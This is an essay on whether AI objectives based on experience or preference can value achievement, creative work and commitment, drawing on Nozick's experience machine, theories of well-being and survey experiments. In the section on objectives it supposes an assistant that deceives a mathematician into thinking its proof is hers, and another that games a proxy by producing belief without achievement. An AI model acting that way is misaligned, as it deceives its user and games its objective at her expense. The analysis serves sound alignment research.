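# Whether Objectives Based on Experience or Preference Can Capture Achievement, Creative Work and Commitment

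## The question and the concepts it needs

The objective of an artificial intelligence system is the rule it uses to score outcomes, and the system acts to raise the score. Many proposals for capable systems base the score on how people feel, what they report about their lives or what they prefer. People also seem to value things that are not feelings. A novelist wants to have written the book and would not settle for a false belief that she had. Some people keep a promise that nobody will ever check. Philosophers discuss such cases under the heading of well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as what is ultimately good for a person. A non-experiential good is something that may make a life better beyond any difference it makes to how the life feels. Achievement, creative work and commitment are candidates. Commitment here means a standing resolve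 that a person keeps to even when another option would suit her better at the time.

Alignment is the task of making powerful AI act in line with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits it into a technical part, how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to build in. He doubts that engineers can finish the technical part first and add the values afterwards, because the method they use may limit which values will fit. For example, a method that maximises a score suits utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. It is much less suited to a theory on which rights may not be overridden for the sake of a higher total.

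### Four histories of one theorem

A mathematician works on a theorem for ten years. Her story can then go four ways. Each is a history, meaning the full course of events, including who did what and why, as opposed to the final state.

- A: she proves the theorem.
- B: she believes that she has proved it, but her proof contains an error that nobody ever finds.
- C: an AI assistant proves it and lets her think that the proof is hers.
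- D: the assistant proves it, and she knows.

We assume that A, B and C feel exactly the same, to her and to everyone else, and always will. If the error in B were on a page she reads, her experience would differ slightly from her experience in A. The error is therefore in a long computer check on which the proof relies, where a fault makes the program skip some cases without changing how the output looks. C is harder, since a real person would remember what she had and had not worked out, so we have to assume that her memories in C match those in A. The case thus holds experience fixed while the facts vary. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that feeds its user a convincing life, does this on a larger scale.

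Something close to D now happens to working mathematicians. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, twice saw an OpenAI model solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He found it "very strange and not particularly pleasant", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* describes how a young mathematician named Stadlmann narrowly avoided a similar experience, publishing a proof about the gaps between prime numbers only days before several AI companies announced numerically stronger results.

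Other cases fall between A and D. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of specialists in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, confirmed it and congratulated him "on this achievement". A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* is more guarded, because the solution runs to roughly 250,000 pages and human readers will need a while to satisfy themselves that it is correct. A and D are pure cases, so they leave open how much of such an achievement belongs to the person.

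### What four theories imply about her life

In 1984, Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. His division became standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one. When considering the mathematician, it helps to add experientialism, which is broader than hedonism, though writers on well-being often fail to distinguish the two.

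Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life good for the person living it. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, and A, B and C are equal on both. J.S. Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of basic bodily pleasure. Quality could distinguish A from B only if it depended on something other than how the pleasure feels, and Mill's critics have long replied that such a view is no longer hedonism. How good D is for her depends on how she takes the news. If she reacts as Gowers did, D is worse for her than A.

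Experientialists agree that only experiences make a life good, but they allow more than pleasure to count. Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, defends a version on which novelty, aesthetic value, the experience of compassion and a sense of self-understanding also contribute, as long as the person enjoys them. His reason is the old objection that hedonism ranks a very simple life above a rich one whenever the simple life is more pleasant. The wider view still ranks A, B and C equally, because her sense of having understood something is just as vivid in B, where it is mistaken. It can differ from hedonism about D, because the assistant's proof may be surprising and beautiful, and if she enjoys reading it, that experience counts for more than the pleasure it gives.

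Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that what the person wants comes about. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on the standard version, the wanted state of affairs only has to occur, and the person need not feel any fulfilment. How well each case goes for the mathematician therefore depends on what she wanted. Her desire that the theorem be proved is fulfilled in A, C and D, but her desire to prove it herself is fulfilled only in A. Someone who has given ten years to a problem probably has both desires, and may never have had to work out how strong each is relative to the other. A mathematician who cared about the theorem only because a friend's work in physics rested on it would be no worse off in C or D than in A, as far as that desire is concerned.

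Many desire theorists correct for ignorance by counting what a person would want if she knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts. This handles cases like Heathwood's cherry pie, in which a man craves the pie without knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. The correction has trouble with the mathematician, because if she knew all the facts she would already know the proof and could hardly still want to discover it. It helps to count instead what her informed self would want for her actual, uninformed self, which is a standard repair for other problems with informed desires.

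Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, name knowledge, friendship and achievement among the usual entries. On this view, she has both the achievement and the knowledge in A, and neither in B. In C and D she can come to know the theorem without having achieved it, and in C she is also wrong about a large part of her own life. The standard complaints are that nobody can say why these items and no others belong on the list, or how to weigh them, and that a person might neither enjoy nor want a listed good. Some theorists answer the last complaint with a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. For a woman who has wanted this theorem for ten years, A ranks first on both the hybrid and the plain list.

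Even in D, it is uncertain how much she knows, because she might know that the theorem is true and still not know why. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a machine-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the mathematicians interviewed believed the 166-page proof was technically correct, but that James Maynard of Oxford said it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

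| Theory | A: she proves it | B: hidden error | C: assistant's proof, she thinks it hers | D: assistant's proof, she knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good | Same as A | Same as A | Depends on how knowing feels |
| Experientialism | Good | Same as A | Same as A | Depends on the whole experience |
| Desire theory, "that the theorem be proved" | Comes true | Does not | Comes true | Comes true |
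| Desire theory, "that I prove it" | Comes true | Does not | Does not | Does not |
| Objective list theory | Achievement and knowledge | Neither | Knowledge only | Knowledge only, if she can follow the proof |

Desire theory and objective list theory can both imply that A is best for her but give different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Aristotle in holding that people want to write a great novel because they think it is a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy a desire. If that is right, her wish to prove the theorem herself is evidence that doing so is good for her, but it isn't what makes it good. This matters to anyone who builds a system around preferences, because evidence can be misleading, and a designer who treats preferences as evidence has a reason to correct them.

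### From theories to objectives

Each theory of well-being suggests an objective for an AI system but is not yet an objective itself. Gabriel lists six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. He also points out that an act, such as theft, can serve someone's interests and still be wrong. We can use a little notation to show what two large families of the suggested objectives can and cannot do.

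Write h for a history and U(h) for the score that an objective gives it. Write E(h) for the stream of experience in h, meaning what events are like from the inside for the people who live through them. An objective is experience-based if, for some function f,

U(h) = f(E(h)).

For Bentham, f adds up pleasure by intensity and duration and subtracts pain. Van der Deijl's view needs a more complicated f. The mathematician's case applies to all of them:

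E(A) = E(B) = E(C), by stipulation.
So f(E(A)) = f(E(B)) = f(E(C)), which is to say U(A) = U(B) = U(C).

No refinement of f can break the tie, because f's inputs are the same in all three histories. Anyone who thinks that A is better for her than B must therefore reject every objective of this form. A hedonist can accept the tie, and the argument does not prove that this is a mistake.

One response is to widen the notion of experience. Some philosophers of mind hold that facts outside a person help determine the content of her mental states, so that proving a theorem and only seeming to prove it are different experiences even if she cannot tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why the world, if it can change her experience without her noticing, should not change the value of that experience directly. Widening the notion helps a designer little, because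 E(h) would then include facts about who proved what, and the system would have to track those facts just as it would under an objective that explicitly valued achievement.

Suppose that the objective counts her pleasure and that knowing about the assistant's part in D disappoints her. Then C scores higher than D under the formula, and an assistant that already has the proof raises its score by hiding where the proof came from, which people can find troubling even if they don't believe achievement has value.

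Preference-based objectives do not have this form unless all of a person's desires concern her own experience. Suppose the score is the sum of the weights of her fulfilled desires, with weight 1 on the theorem being proved and weight 3 on her proving it. Then A scores 4, C and D score 1 each, and B scores 0. These scores depend on facts that E(h) leaves out, so the two-line argument does not apply to them. Showing that such objectives fail would require a different argument, which could concern the weights. A system that had recorded only her desire for the theorem to be proved would give A, C and D the same score, although she would not.

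### Three tests for an objective

There are three tests for every kind of objective: whether it can represent the good in question, whether a system can learn that good from the available evidence, and whether the learned objective still captures that good when a capable system pursues it.

An objective's formula determines which kinds of value it can represent. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem herself, and doing so has value beyond how it feels. An experience-based objective cannot count that value, whatever data it is given. A preference-based objective can, provided that she wants to prove the theorem herself and not only to have the experience of proving it.

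Learning raises separate problems, which require some terms from AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, where reward is a number that signals how well it is doing. Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or words, so that a system can pursue it. One method infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Gabriel notes that many reward functions always fit the same behaviour, and that choices reveal little about situations people seldom meet. A woman might spend ten years at a desk because she wants the theorem proved or because she wants to prove it herself. Her answer to an assistant that offered to finish the job would show which she wanted, but until very recently no mathematician had received such an offer.

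Another method trains a system using a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate an output. When developers fit the reward model to people's comparisons between outputs, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The mathematician would rate A, B and C identically because she cannot tell them apart. Her ratings could therefore omit the difference between them, even if a full statement of her desires would include it.

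The test of pursuit concerns what happens once a system is good at raising its score. Gabriel's example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which an artificial agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles indefinitely, scoring highly but never finishing the race. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted, and he warns that the outcome that scores best on even an almost correct proxy could be disastrous. The mathematician's belief that she has proved the theorem is a fair proxy for her having proved it as long as mathematicians work alone and check each other's papers. An assistant that can produce the belief directly can reach the same score more easily that way, and the result is B or C.

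## The experience machine argument and the replies to it

Anyone who ranks history A above history B has to explain why a difference that the mathematician never notices should affect how well her life goes. Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) is the best-known attempt to show that such differences matter. For decades most philosophers thought that it had refuted hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, specialists have become less confident since about 2010. The argument now has several versions, some stronger than others.

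### The tank and the machines that follow it

Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. She is actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library based on research into other people's lives, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While she is in the tank, she doesn't know she is there.

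Nozick rules out some easy reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them, and a few moments of distress beforehand are minor compared with a lifetime of bliss. He still expects readers to refuse, and he suggests three reasons why.

One reason Nozick gives for not plugging into the experience machine is that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want some experiences only because they want to do the activity itself. A novelist, for example, looks forward to the feeling of finishing a book because she wants to finish it. Nozick asks in brackets why people want to do these activities rather than merely experience them, but he doesn't answer the question.

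People also want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick calls someone who has been in the tank for years "an indeterminate blob". He thinks there is no fact about whether such a person is courageous, kind or witty, and that plugging in is therefore a kind of suicide.

His remaining reason is that the machine limits its user to a reality no deeper than what people can construct, and many people want to stay open to contact with something deeper. He thinks this explains why arguments about psychoactive drugs get so heated, since some people see the drugs as small experience machines and others see them as a way to reach a deeper reality.

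Nozick then imagines further machines that would supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, as long as she is still herself. He is sure that nobody would use it and then enter the experience machine, so something must matter besides experience and character. Perhaps people want to make a difference to the world. A result machine would satisfy that desire by bringing about any result that its user would have brought about. This is close to history D, in which the assistant proves the theorem and the mathematician knows it. The result is real and nobody deceives her, but she hasn't proved anything. Nozick is most disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us. He suggests that people may want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

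He does not develop the suggestion, because the passage is part of a discussion of animals. He thinks that until someone works out what matters to people besides experience, and shows that it does not apply to animals, we cannot reasonably claim that only animals' feelings limit how we may treat them.

Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989) to discuss well-being. In this version, the user enters for the rest of her life and forgets having chosen to. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and an optional random device adds some uncertainty. Nozick asks whether this would be the best life, or tie for best. He separates this question from two others that readers tend to raise: whether anyone can know that she isn't already in such a machine, and whether the experiences inside it make up a real world.

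Nozick also gives a case without a machine, in which parents wish their daughter a life full of satisfactions that all rest on deceptions she will never detect. She takes pride in her artistic accomplishments, while the critics and her friends only pretend to admire the work and laugh at it behind her back. Few parents would call this a wonderful life. Nozick's explanation is that such a person wants her work to be good and enjoys it because she thinks it is.

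### From refusing the machine to comparing two lives

Many readers have taken Nozick to argue from what people would choose. Spelled out, that argument runs:

1. Most of us would refuse to enter the machine for life, even though it offers better experiences than we would otherwise have.
2. If we cared only about our experiences, we would enter.
3. So we care about something besides our experiences.
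4. What we care about for its own sake is good for us.
5. So something besides experience is good for us.

The first two premises are open to doubt because people may refuse for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They may expect the machine to break down, feel they owe it to their families to stay, or prefer what they are used to. Surveys suggest that this last preference explains part of the result. The argument has a larger gap at premise 4. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, grants that Nozick has shown that people care about more than experience, but objects that he reaches a claim about well-being only by relying on an ambiguity in the word "matters". Something can matter to me in the sense that I want it, or in the sense that my life goes better with it.

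Silverstein illustrates the difference with a world in which tobacco companies have added a powerfully addictive chemical to cigarettes. Nearly everyone there wants to smoke just for the sake of smoking, though they don't enjoy it. When offered a cure, they refuse it because smoking is all they want. So something can be worthless even if nearly everyone wants it for its own sake. A defender of the experience machine argument can still make the weaker claim that the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that it is good for them. But the defender would then have to show that this explains people's refusal to enter the machine better than every alternative does.

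Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, denies that Nozick ever inferred what is valuable from what people would choose. In 1989 Nozick wrote that the connection to actuality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it. Bramble reads the argument as having only two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism entails that it would be. He takes asking readers whether they would plug in as a way of getting them to see the first premise. They could instead ask whether it would be best for a stranger to spend her life in a machine that in fact never fails. Bramble thinks Nozick gives no argument for the first premise and relies on readers to find it obvious, as even some people sympathetic to hedonism do. Fred Feldman disputes this reading of the 1974 text, where Nozick writes about what matters to us and never mentions well-being,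 but concedes that it fits the 1989 book better.

If Bramble is right, the experience machine is also a problem for desire theorists. Some people say they would happily plug in and have no wish for real accomplishment or friendship. A desire theorist has to say that the machine would be best for them. But Bramble finds that most of us think these people are mistaken about their own good.

*How to Use the Experience Machine* (Lin, 2015) recommends a version of the thought experiment in which nobody chooses anything. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018), which criticises this version, describes two people whose lives feel exactly the same throughout. One lives in the ordinary world, while the other lives in an experience machine and no one cares about him or depends on him.

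1. The person in the ordinary world has more well-being than the person in the machine.
2. If hedonism is true, he does not have more.
3. So hedonism is false.

The comparison has the same structure as the one between histories A and B, and it works equally well against experientialism. It is stronger than the argument from choice because it needs no premise linking what people want to what is good for them. It also removes most of the reasons for refusing the machine that have nothing to do with reality, such as giving up a familiar life, leaving friends behind or worrying about a power cut. Since the two people's experiences match, any difference in their well-being has to come from something other than experience. Lin concludes that the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

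A committed hedonist will deny that the first person is better off, and may complain that the premise assumes what Lin set out to prove. Lin points out that the premises of any valid argument cannot all be true unless the conclusion is. A premise would be unfair if nobody had reason to accept it without already rejecting hedonism, but the judgement about the two lives does not seem to depend on rejecting hedonism first. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) asks philosophers to take hedonism more seriously, and he describes such a pair of lives himself, one of which includes writing a great novel and making important scientific discoveries. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people seem to judge the real life better.

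Bramble thinks the new premise substantially weakens the objection, because he finds it much more plausible that two lives which feel the same are equally good than that a woman halfway through her life would do best to plug in. Weijers and Nicholls raise a different difficulty, which they call the freebie problem. Suppose a man gives probability p to the view that contact with reality is good in itself, and thinks it would add v to a life if that view is right. When two lives feel the same, the real one is better in expectation by p × v, which is above zero however small p is. With p at 0.05 and v at 10, he has a reason worth 0.5 to pick the real life and no reason to pick the other, since he gives up no pleasure by choosing reality. He can therefore choose it even if he is 95 per cent sure of hedonism.

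That is a good reason to distrust a survey that asks people to choose between the lives. It weakens Lin's premise less, because that premise is a judgement about how well each life goes. Someone who is nearly sure of hedonism would say that the two lives are probably equally good, even if they chose the real one as a precaution.

The judgement might also be about something other than well-being. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that we prefer the real life for a moral reason, which is that it does some good in the world. We can test this with the case of a woman who works out a proof for her own satisfaction and burns the pages. Nobody else gains from her work, but it still seems to matter for her whether the proof was sound, though perhaps less obviously. Silverstein raises a version of the worry that is harder to answer. A life in the machine may be a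 poor example of a human life, or unattractive to contemplate, and still go very well for the person living it. He doubts that we can separate these judgements by relying on our intuitions. Nozick's example of the deceived child helps here, because what parents want for a child's own sake is close to what philosophers mean by her well-being. But parents also want to admire their children, so the example doesn't fully separate well-being from what we admire either.

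A hedonist can instead reject the second premise. Feldman has proposed truth-adjusted hedonism, on which a pleasure adds more to a person's well-being when she takes it in something true. The mathematician's pleasure at having proved the theorem would then count for more in A than in B. Lin doubts that this is still hedonism. Either way, it isn't an experience-based objective, because two histories with the same E(h) can receive different scores.

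### Explaining the judgement away

Someone who finds Lin's premise obvious might trust it less after reading Silverstein's account of where the judgement comes from. Silverstein starts with a theory from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, on which a desire grows stronger when acting on it brings happiness and weaker when acting on it brings unhappiness. A student may take up philosophy because she enjoys it and later want to do it for its own sake, so that she keeps going for a while even when the enjoyment stops. Silverstein combines this theory with Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it. Together these imply that people learn through ordinary life to want other things more than happiness. One of those things is staying in touch with reality, because people find again and again that deception ends in suffering.

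In the experience machine, a person who aims at her own happiness always gets it. Silverstein concludes that our horror at the machine shows our intuitions are working properly, but that they are useless in a case so unlike the world that formed them. He also argues, more boldly, that if all our desires trace back to happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself.

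The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument depends on people being moved only by pleasure, and that those who turn down a blissful machine are evidence against that assumption. I don't think this is fair to Silverstein, who says plainly that people come to want other things for their own sake. He claims that happiness shaped those wants.

Bramble's questions are harder for him to answer. Bramble asks how a person's desire for contact with reality in their own life could lead them to judge that a stranger would be worse off without it. Bramble finds that judgement compelling but doubts that he has the desire that is supposed to produce it. He also asks which judgements about well-being would survive the same objection. If conditioning discredits the judgement that contact with reality is good for people, a hedonist needs to show that the judgement that pleasure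 is good for them has a better source.

Lin has a convincing answer to the bolder conclusion. If evolution gave people their values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, nobody would infer that reproduction is the only good, or that the belief in its goodness is more reliable than other beliefs about value. Similarly, happiness could have produced all our desires without being the only thing worth desiring.

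Silverstein's more modest point, that intuitions about fantastic cases are unreliable, somewhat weakens the argument from the experience machine. It is less effective against the cases of the deceived artist and the mathematician with a hidden error, since people do sometimes learn after a scholar's death that the work he was proudest of was wrong. They can ask what that meant for his life without imagining any new technology. Silverstein can still ask, with the hedonist, why something that never affects a person's experience should make her worse off. Nozick answers that she wanted the thing itself and was pleased because she believed she had it. A hedonist will reply that this describes what she wanted but does not show that she was harmed.

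Crisp gives an evolutionary explanation of why we value accomplishment, which Fletcher (2007) reconstructs in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* from Crisp's book *Reasons and the Good*. Among our hunter-gatherer ancestors, those who brought back more food would have received a larger share of it, along with esteem and status. People who prized accomplishment would have tried harder and done better. Prizing honesty and genuineness would also have helped, by protecting them from deception. So we would probably value real success even if it benefited no one beyond the enjoyment it brings. Crisp wonders whether our attachment to accomplishment might be "a kind of collective bad faith", but he concedes that this story alone doesn't show that accomplishment has no value of its own.

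Fletcher replies that the same kind of story applies to pleasure. Natural selection gave animals pleasure and pain because these feelings moved them towards food and mates and away from injury, and people who valued pleasure would have benefited from doing so. If an evolutionary origin casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, it casts the same doubt on the value of pleasure, the one thing Crisp needs to keep. Evolution presumably also helped shape our capacity for arithmetic, and nobody doubts arithmetic for that reason. A hedonist might say that the goodness of pleasure is evident to anyone feeling it, whatever its origin. That would be a real difference, but people who have worked for years at something difficult often say that the value of having done it is evident too.

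The hunting story has another weakness. A band rewards the hunter it believes killed the deer. This explains well why people want others to credit them with success, and why actually succeeding is usually the best way to get that credit. It explains less well why the mathematician should care, on reflection, about an error that no one will ever find. Crisp could say that a general liking for real success was simpler for evolution to produce than one with an exception for undetectable failures. That is plausible, but it takes the story some way beyond hunting.

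### Keeping the experience of achieving

Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, defends a form of experientialism that goes further than van der Deijl's, since he leaves open whether a good experience has to include any pleasure. He agrees with much of what makes life in the machine look poor. He also rejects hedonism, arguing that someone excited to hear a new orchestra after reading about its unique sound would be deeply disappointed to receive the pleasure of the concert without the sound.

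Kraut replaces accomplishment with a sense of accomplishment. He starts from Aristotle's remark that a person could be virtuous and sleep through his whole life, and nobody would envy him. Kraut thinks that knowledge, love and accomplishment likewise do a person no good if nothing in her conscious life corresponds to them. Frustration and obstacles can also belong to a good experience when they form part of a larger whole. So a machine built to Kraut's specification would give the mathematician ten years of false starts as well as the thrill of the last line.

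Kraut's other examples are meant to show that illusion does no harm. A three-year-old who plugs in to taste chocolate cake without interruption has chosen badly, but she would have chosen just as badly if the cake were real and never made her ill. The problem is that her life is too narrow. A music lover in the machine hears Bach's sonatas for unaccompanied violin, perfectly played, though there is no real violin or room. Kraut sees no reason to think him worse off than a man who hears the same sounds in a concert hall. He warns that if Nozick's argument shows that this life is bad, it also shows that a life spent reading novels is bad, since the reader sits alone, changes nothing in the world and thinks about people who never existed.

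These are good examples, but they all concern people who receive something. Kraut explains that the cake may as well be an illusion because we want a sensory experience from cake, not an action. By the same reasoning, an illusion could matter a great deal when we want to do something. The listener wants to hear the sonata, but a violinist who has practised it for years wants to play it, and she hasn't played it if the machine supplies the notes. The argument from sleep is similarly limited. It shows that an achievement may be worth nothing to a person who is never aware of it, which someone who values achievement can accept. It doesn't help us compare A and B, because the mathematician is awake in both.

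Kraut's fallback position is that even if there are non-experiential goods, any amount of them might be worth less than a sufficient amount of good experience. In that case experientialism would be false, but its falsity would make little or no practical difference.

### Real work in an artificial world

Kraut's discussion of reading shows that a person in the experience machine may really be doing some of what she seems to do, which Nozick's description obscures. Suppose the machine puts the actual words of a book into her mind, in order, and she follows the argument, wonders whether to believe it and is surprised by how it ends. The surroundings she experiences are false, but she is really reading, or doing what matters in reading. If she can think in the machine, perhaps she can also decide, struggle and succeed there.

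Bramble describes a machine that would improve the options its user seems to have and let her choose among them, rather than play her a recording of a life, so she would still exercise a kind of free will. She could show courage or fail to, because she would face what she takes to be danger and either run or stay. Nozick's tank seems so bleak partly because it combines deception, passivity, isolation and artificiality. To see which of these affects achievement, we can start with the mathematician proving her theorem in an ordinary office and change one thing at a time.

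A mathematician might put on a headset and work in a simulated study, knowing that it is simulated, with her real colleagues present through headsets of their own. Her proof would be exactly as good as if she had written it in her office. Artificial surroundings would matter if her goal concerned the physical world. A climber who reaches the top of a simulated Everest has not climbed Everest, though she may have done something else that was difficult.

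Someone who proves a theorem alone in a hut and never speaks to anyone again has still proved it. Isolation does rule out achievements that involve other people, such as winning a match or bringing up a child. Nozick objects to isolation for a separate reason, that people want to share the world they live in. He considers a machine that gives everyone matching pieces of one illusion, and finds it less objectionable but still objectionable.

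If she believes that she is in Cambridge when she is in a tank, but works out every step herself, the theorem is still hers. In history C, the assistant lets her think that its proof is her own. Telling her the truth would only turn C into D, where she hasn't proved the theorem either. So the deception in C hides her lack of achievement but doesn't cause it. The deception still wrongs her in other ways, and it may well make her life worse.

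In the passive case, she sits in her own office among colleagues, with no false beliefs, while a device she has agreed to use puts each step of the proof into her head. The theorem is true and she understands it, but she has not proved it. Of the four features, passivity is the only one that removes the achievement in every version of the case. Activity isn't enough for achievement, however, since in History B she did ten years of real work and the proof was wrong.

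So some lives in a virtual world could contain real achievements, and Nozick was too quick if he meant to deny it. This doesn't rescue experientialism, because we can repeat Lin's comparison with both people inside the simulation. Two women spend their lives in identical artificial worlds and have identical experiences. One works out a proof, while the machine produces each of the other's thoughts directly, including the memory of having struggled for the proof. The second woman is wrong about where her proof came from. If we worry that this false belief is what makes her life seem worse, we can give the first woman an equally serious one about something else, such as whether her colleagues are real people. If the first woman's life still seems better for her, the reason can't be contact with the physical world, because neither woman has any. The most likely reason is that only the first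 woman proved the theorem. The case does depend on a distinction between her thinking and the thoughts the machine supplies to the second woman. That distinction may blur, since thoughts supplied in the right order, each prompting the next, might start to count as the second woman's own thinking.

A machine that leaves room for achievement can't guarantee its user every experience she desires. Nozick's machine is supposed to provide any such experience, including that of having written a great novel. But if the writing is really up to her, she may write a bad one. To guarantee the experience, a designer would have to intervene whenever she was about to fail, and each intervention would make the book less her own.

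### What would follow if the argument succeeds

If Lin's premise is true, no experience-based objective can be a complete account of what is good for people. But the argument does not show which good is missing. Unlike the person in the machine, the person in the ordinary world has done things, knows things, chooses freely and is right about his friends. Any of these could account for the difference in well-being, and the comparison inside the simulation isolates achievement only for people who still see a difference there. The argument also does not show whether the missing good is good because people want it, as a desire theorist would say, or good regardless, as Nozick thought.

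Lin's comparison also leaves open how much contact with reality matters. Let the experiences in a life be worth 100, and let contact with reality add w. Lin compares a life worth 100 + w with one worth 100, so anyone who prefers the real life is committed only to w being greater than zero. Nozick's original choice can require a larger w. If the machine offers experiences worth 140 and a woman still judges that staying out is better for her, she must put w above 40. But in Nozick's version, fear of the machine and attachment to the familiar can affect her answer. Lin's comparison therefore isolates the value of reality better but reveals less about its size.

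Nozick guessed that happiness is "only a small part of the interesting story" because it figured so little in his reflections. He accepted that people might sometimes use such a machine, since it could teach them something or give acceptable pleasures in limited doses, and he set aside whether it would be better than a life of torture. Kraut's fallback position is at the opposite extreme, but both positions are compatible with Lin's conclusion. An objective that valued contact with reality at one millionth of a unit would rank the two lives correctly, but a system pursuing it would still put people in the tank whenever the experiences there were slightly better.

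## What surveys and experiments show about valuing more than experience

Nozick expected his readers to refuse the machine, but he never asked a sample of people. Several philosophers have done so since 2010. Their results weaken the argument from choice. They also bear on how much pleasure people would give up to stay in contact with reality, which Lin's comparison leaves open.

### Nozick's own question

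In August 2012 the philosopher Dan Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven versions of the experience machine case. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports that 66 of the 79 students (84 per cent) who read Nozick's 1974 version preferred reality. He found no significant difference between the philosophy and marketing students.

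According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers attributed 34 per cent of the refusals to imaginative resistance, meaning that the students rejected something the thought experiment stipulates, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. He attributed another 10 per cent to overactive imagination, where students found the machine scary or unnatural. The Encyclopedia calls this second label unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out. If we exclude both groups, assuming they don't overlap, about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances remain, so 74 per cent of the remaining students refused.

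In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers follow the stipulations better than laypeople. He found imaginative failures of both kinds in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople who did. One philosopher, for example, explained that his girlfriend would be sad. When Löhr showed philosophers several versions of the case, they were only slightly more consistent than laypeople.

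The share who accept also depends heavily on the wording. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven gave people a much shorter description in 2018, and 29 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent of Weijers's students. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, describes a tidied-up version that he gave to 140 Americans recruited online. He told them to assume that the machine always works, to ignore the effects on family and friends, and to say what would be best for themselves. Of these, 42 per cent said they should accept a permanent place. The 58 per cent majority who refused is a weak basis for calling hedonism refuted.

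### Starting inside the machine

Status quo bias is an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. Psychologists have found it in many kinds of decision, and they often explain it by saying that people give more weight to the disadvantages of a change than to its advantages. Everyone who answers Nozick's question believes they already live in reality, so the bias favours refusing the experience machine.

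In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, the test involves asking her whether reducing it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she needs to explain why the present amount is best. She may have a reason, such as the harm or difficulty of changing it in either direction. If she has none, she probably prefers the present amount because it is the present amount. Adam Kolber had applied much the same idea to Nozick's experience machine in 1994, by asking whether a person already on the machine would get off.

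In an experiment, Felipe De Brigard asked undergraduates to imagine learning that neurophysiologists had plugged their brains into an experience machine by mistake, and that everything so far had been a program designed to give pleasure. They could stay, with no memory of being told this, or go back to real life. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) quotes the scenario in full. One group learned nothing more about their real life, a second learned that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent of the first group chose to leave, compared with 13 per cent of the second and 50 per cent of the third.

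Each group had only 24 students, so the percentages represent 13, 3 and 12 people. The finding that Monaco attracted no more people than an undescribed reality is therefore based on two groups that differed by one student. De Brigard also ran a version in which Mr Smith adds that life outside "is not at all like the life you have experienced so far", and 59 per cent stayed in the machine.

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), De Brigard concludes that status quo bias explains both his results and the usual reaction to Nozick's experience machine, and that this reaction is therefore no evidence that people value contact with reality. He still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds risk aversion as another influence. But about half of his students chose to leave the only life they knew for one they had been told little or nothing about. Status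 quo bias and risk aversion both favoured staying, so something else must have motivated those students. A wish to live in the real world is the obvious candidate, though curiosity is another.

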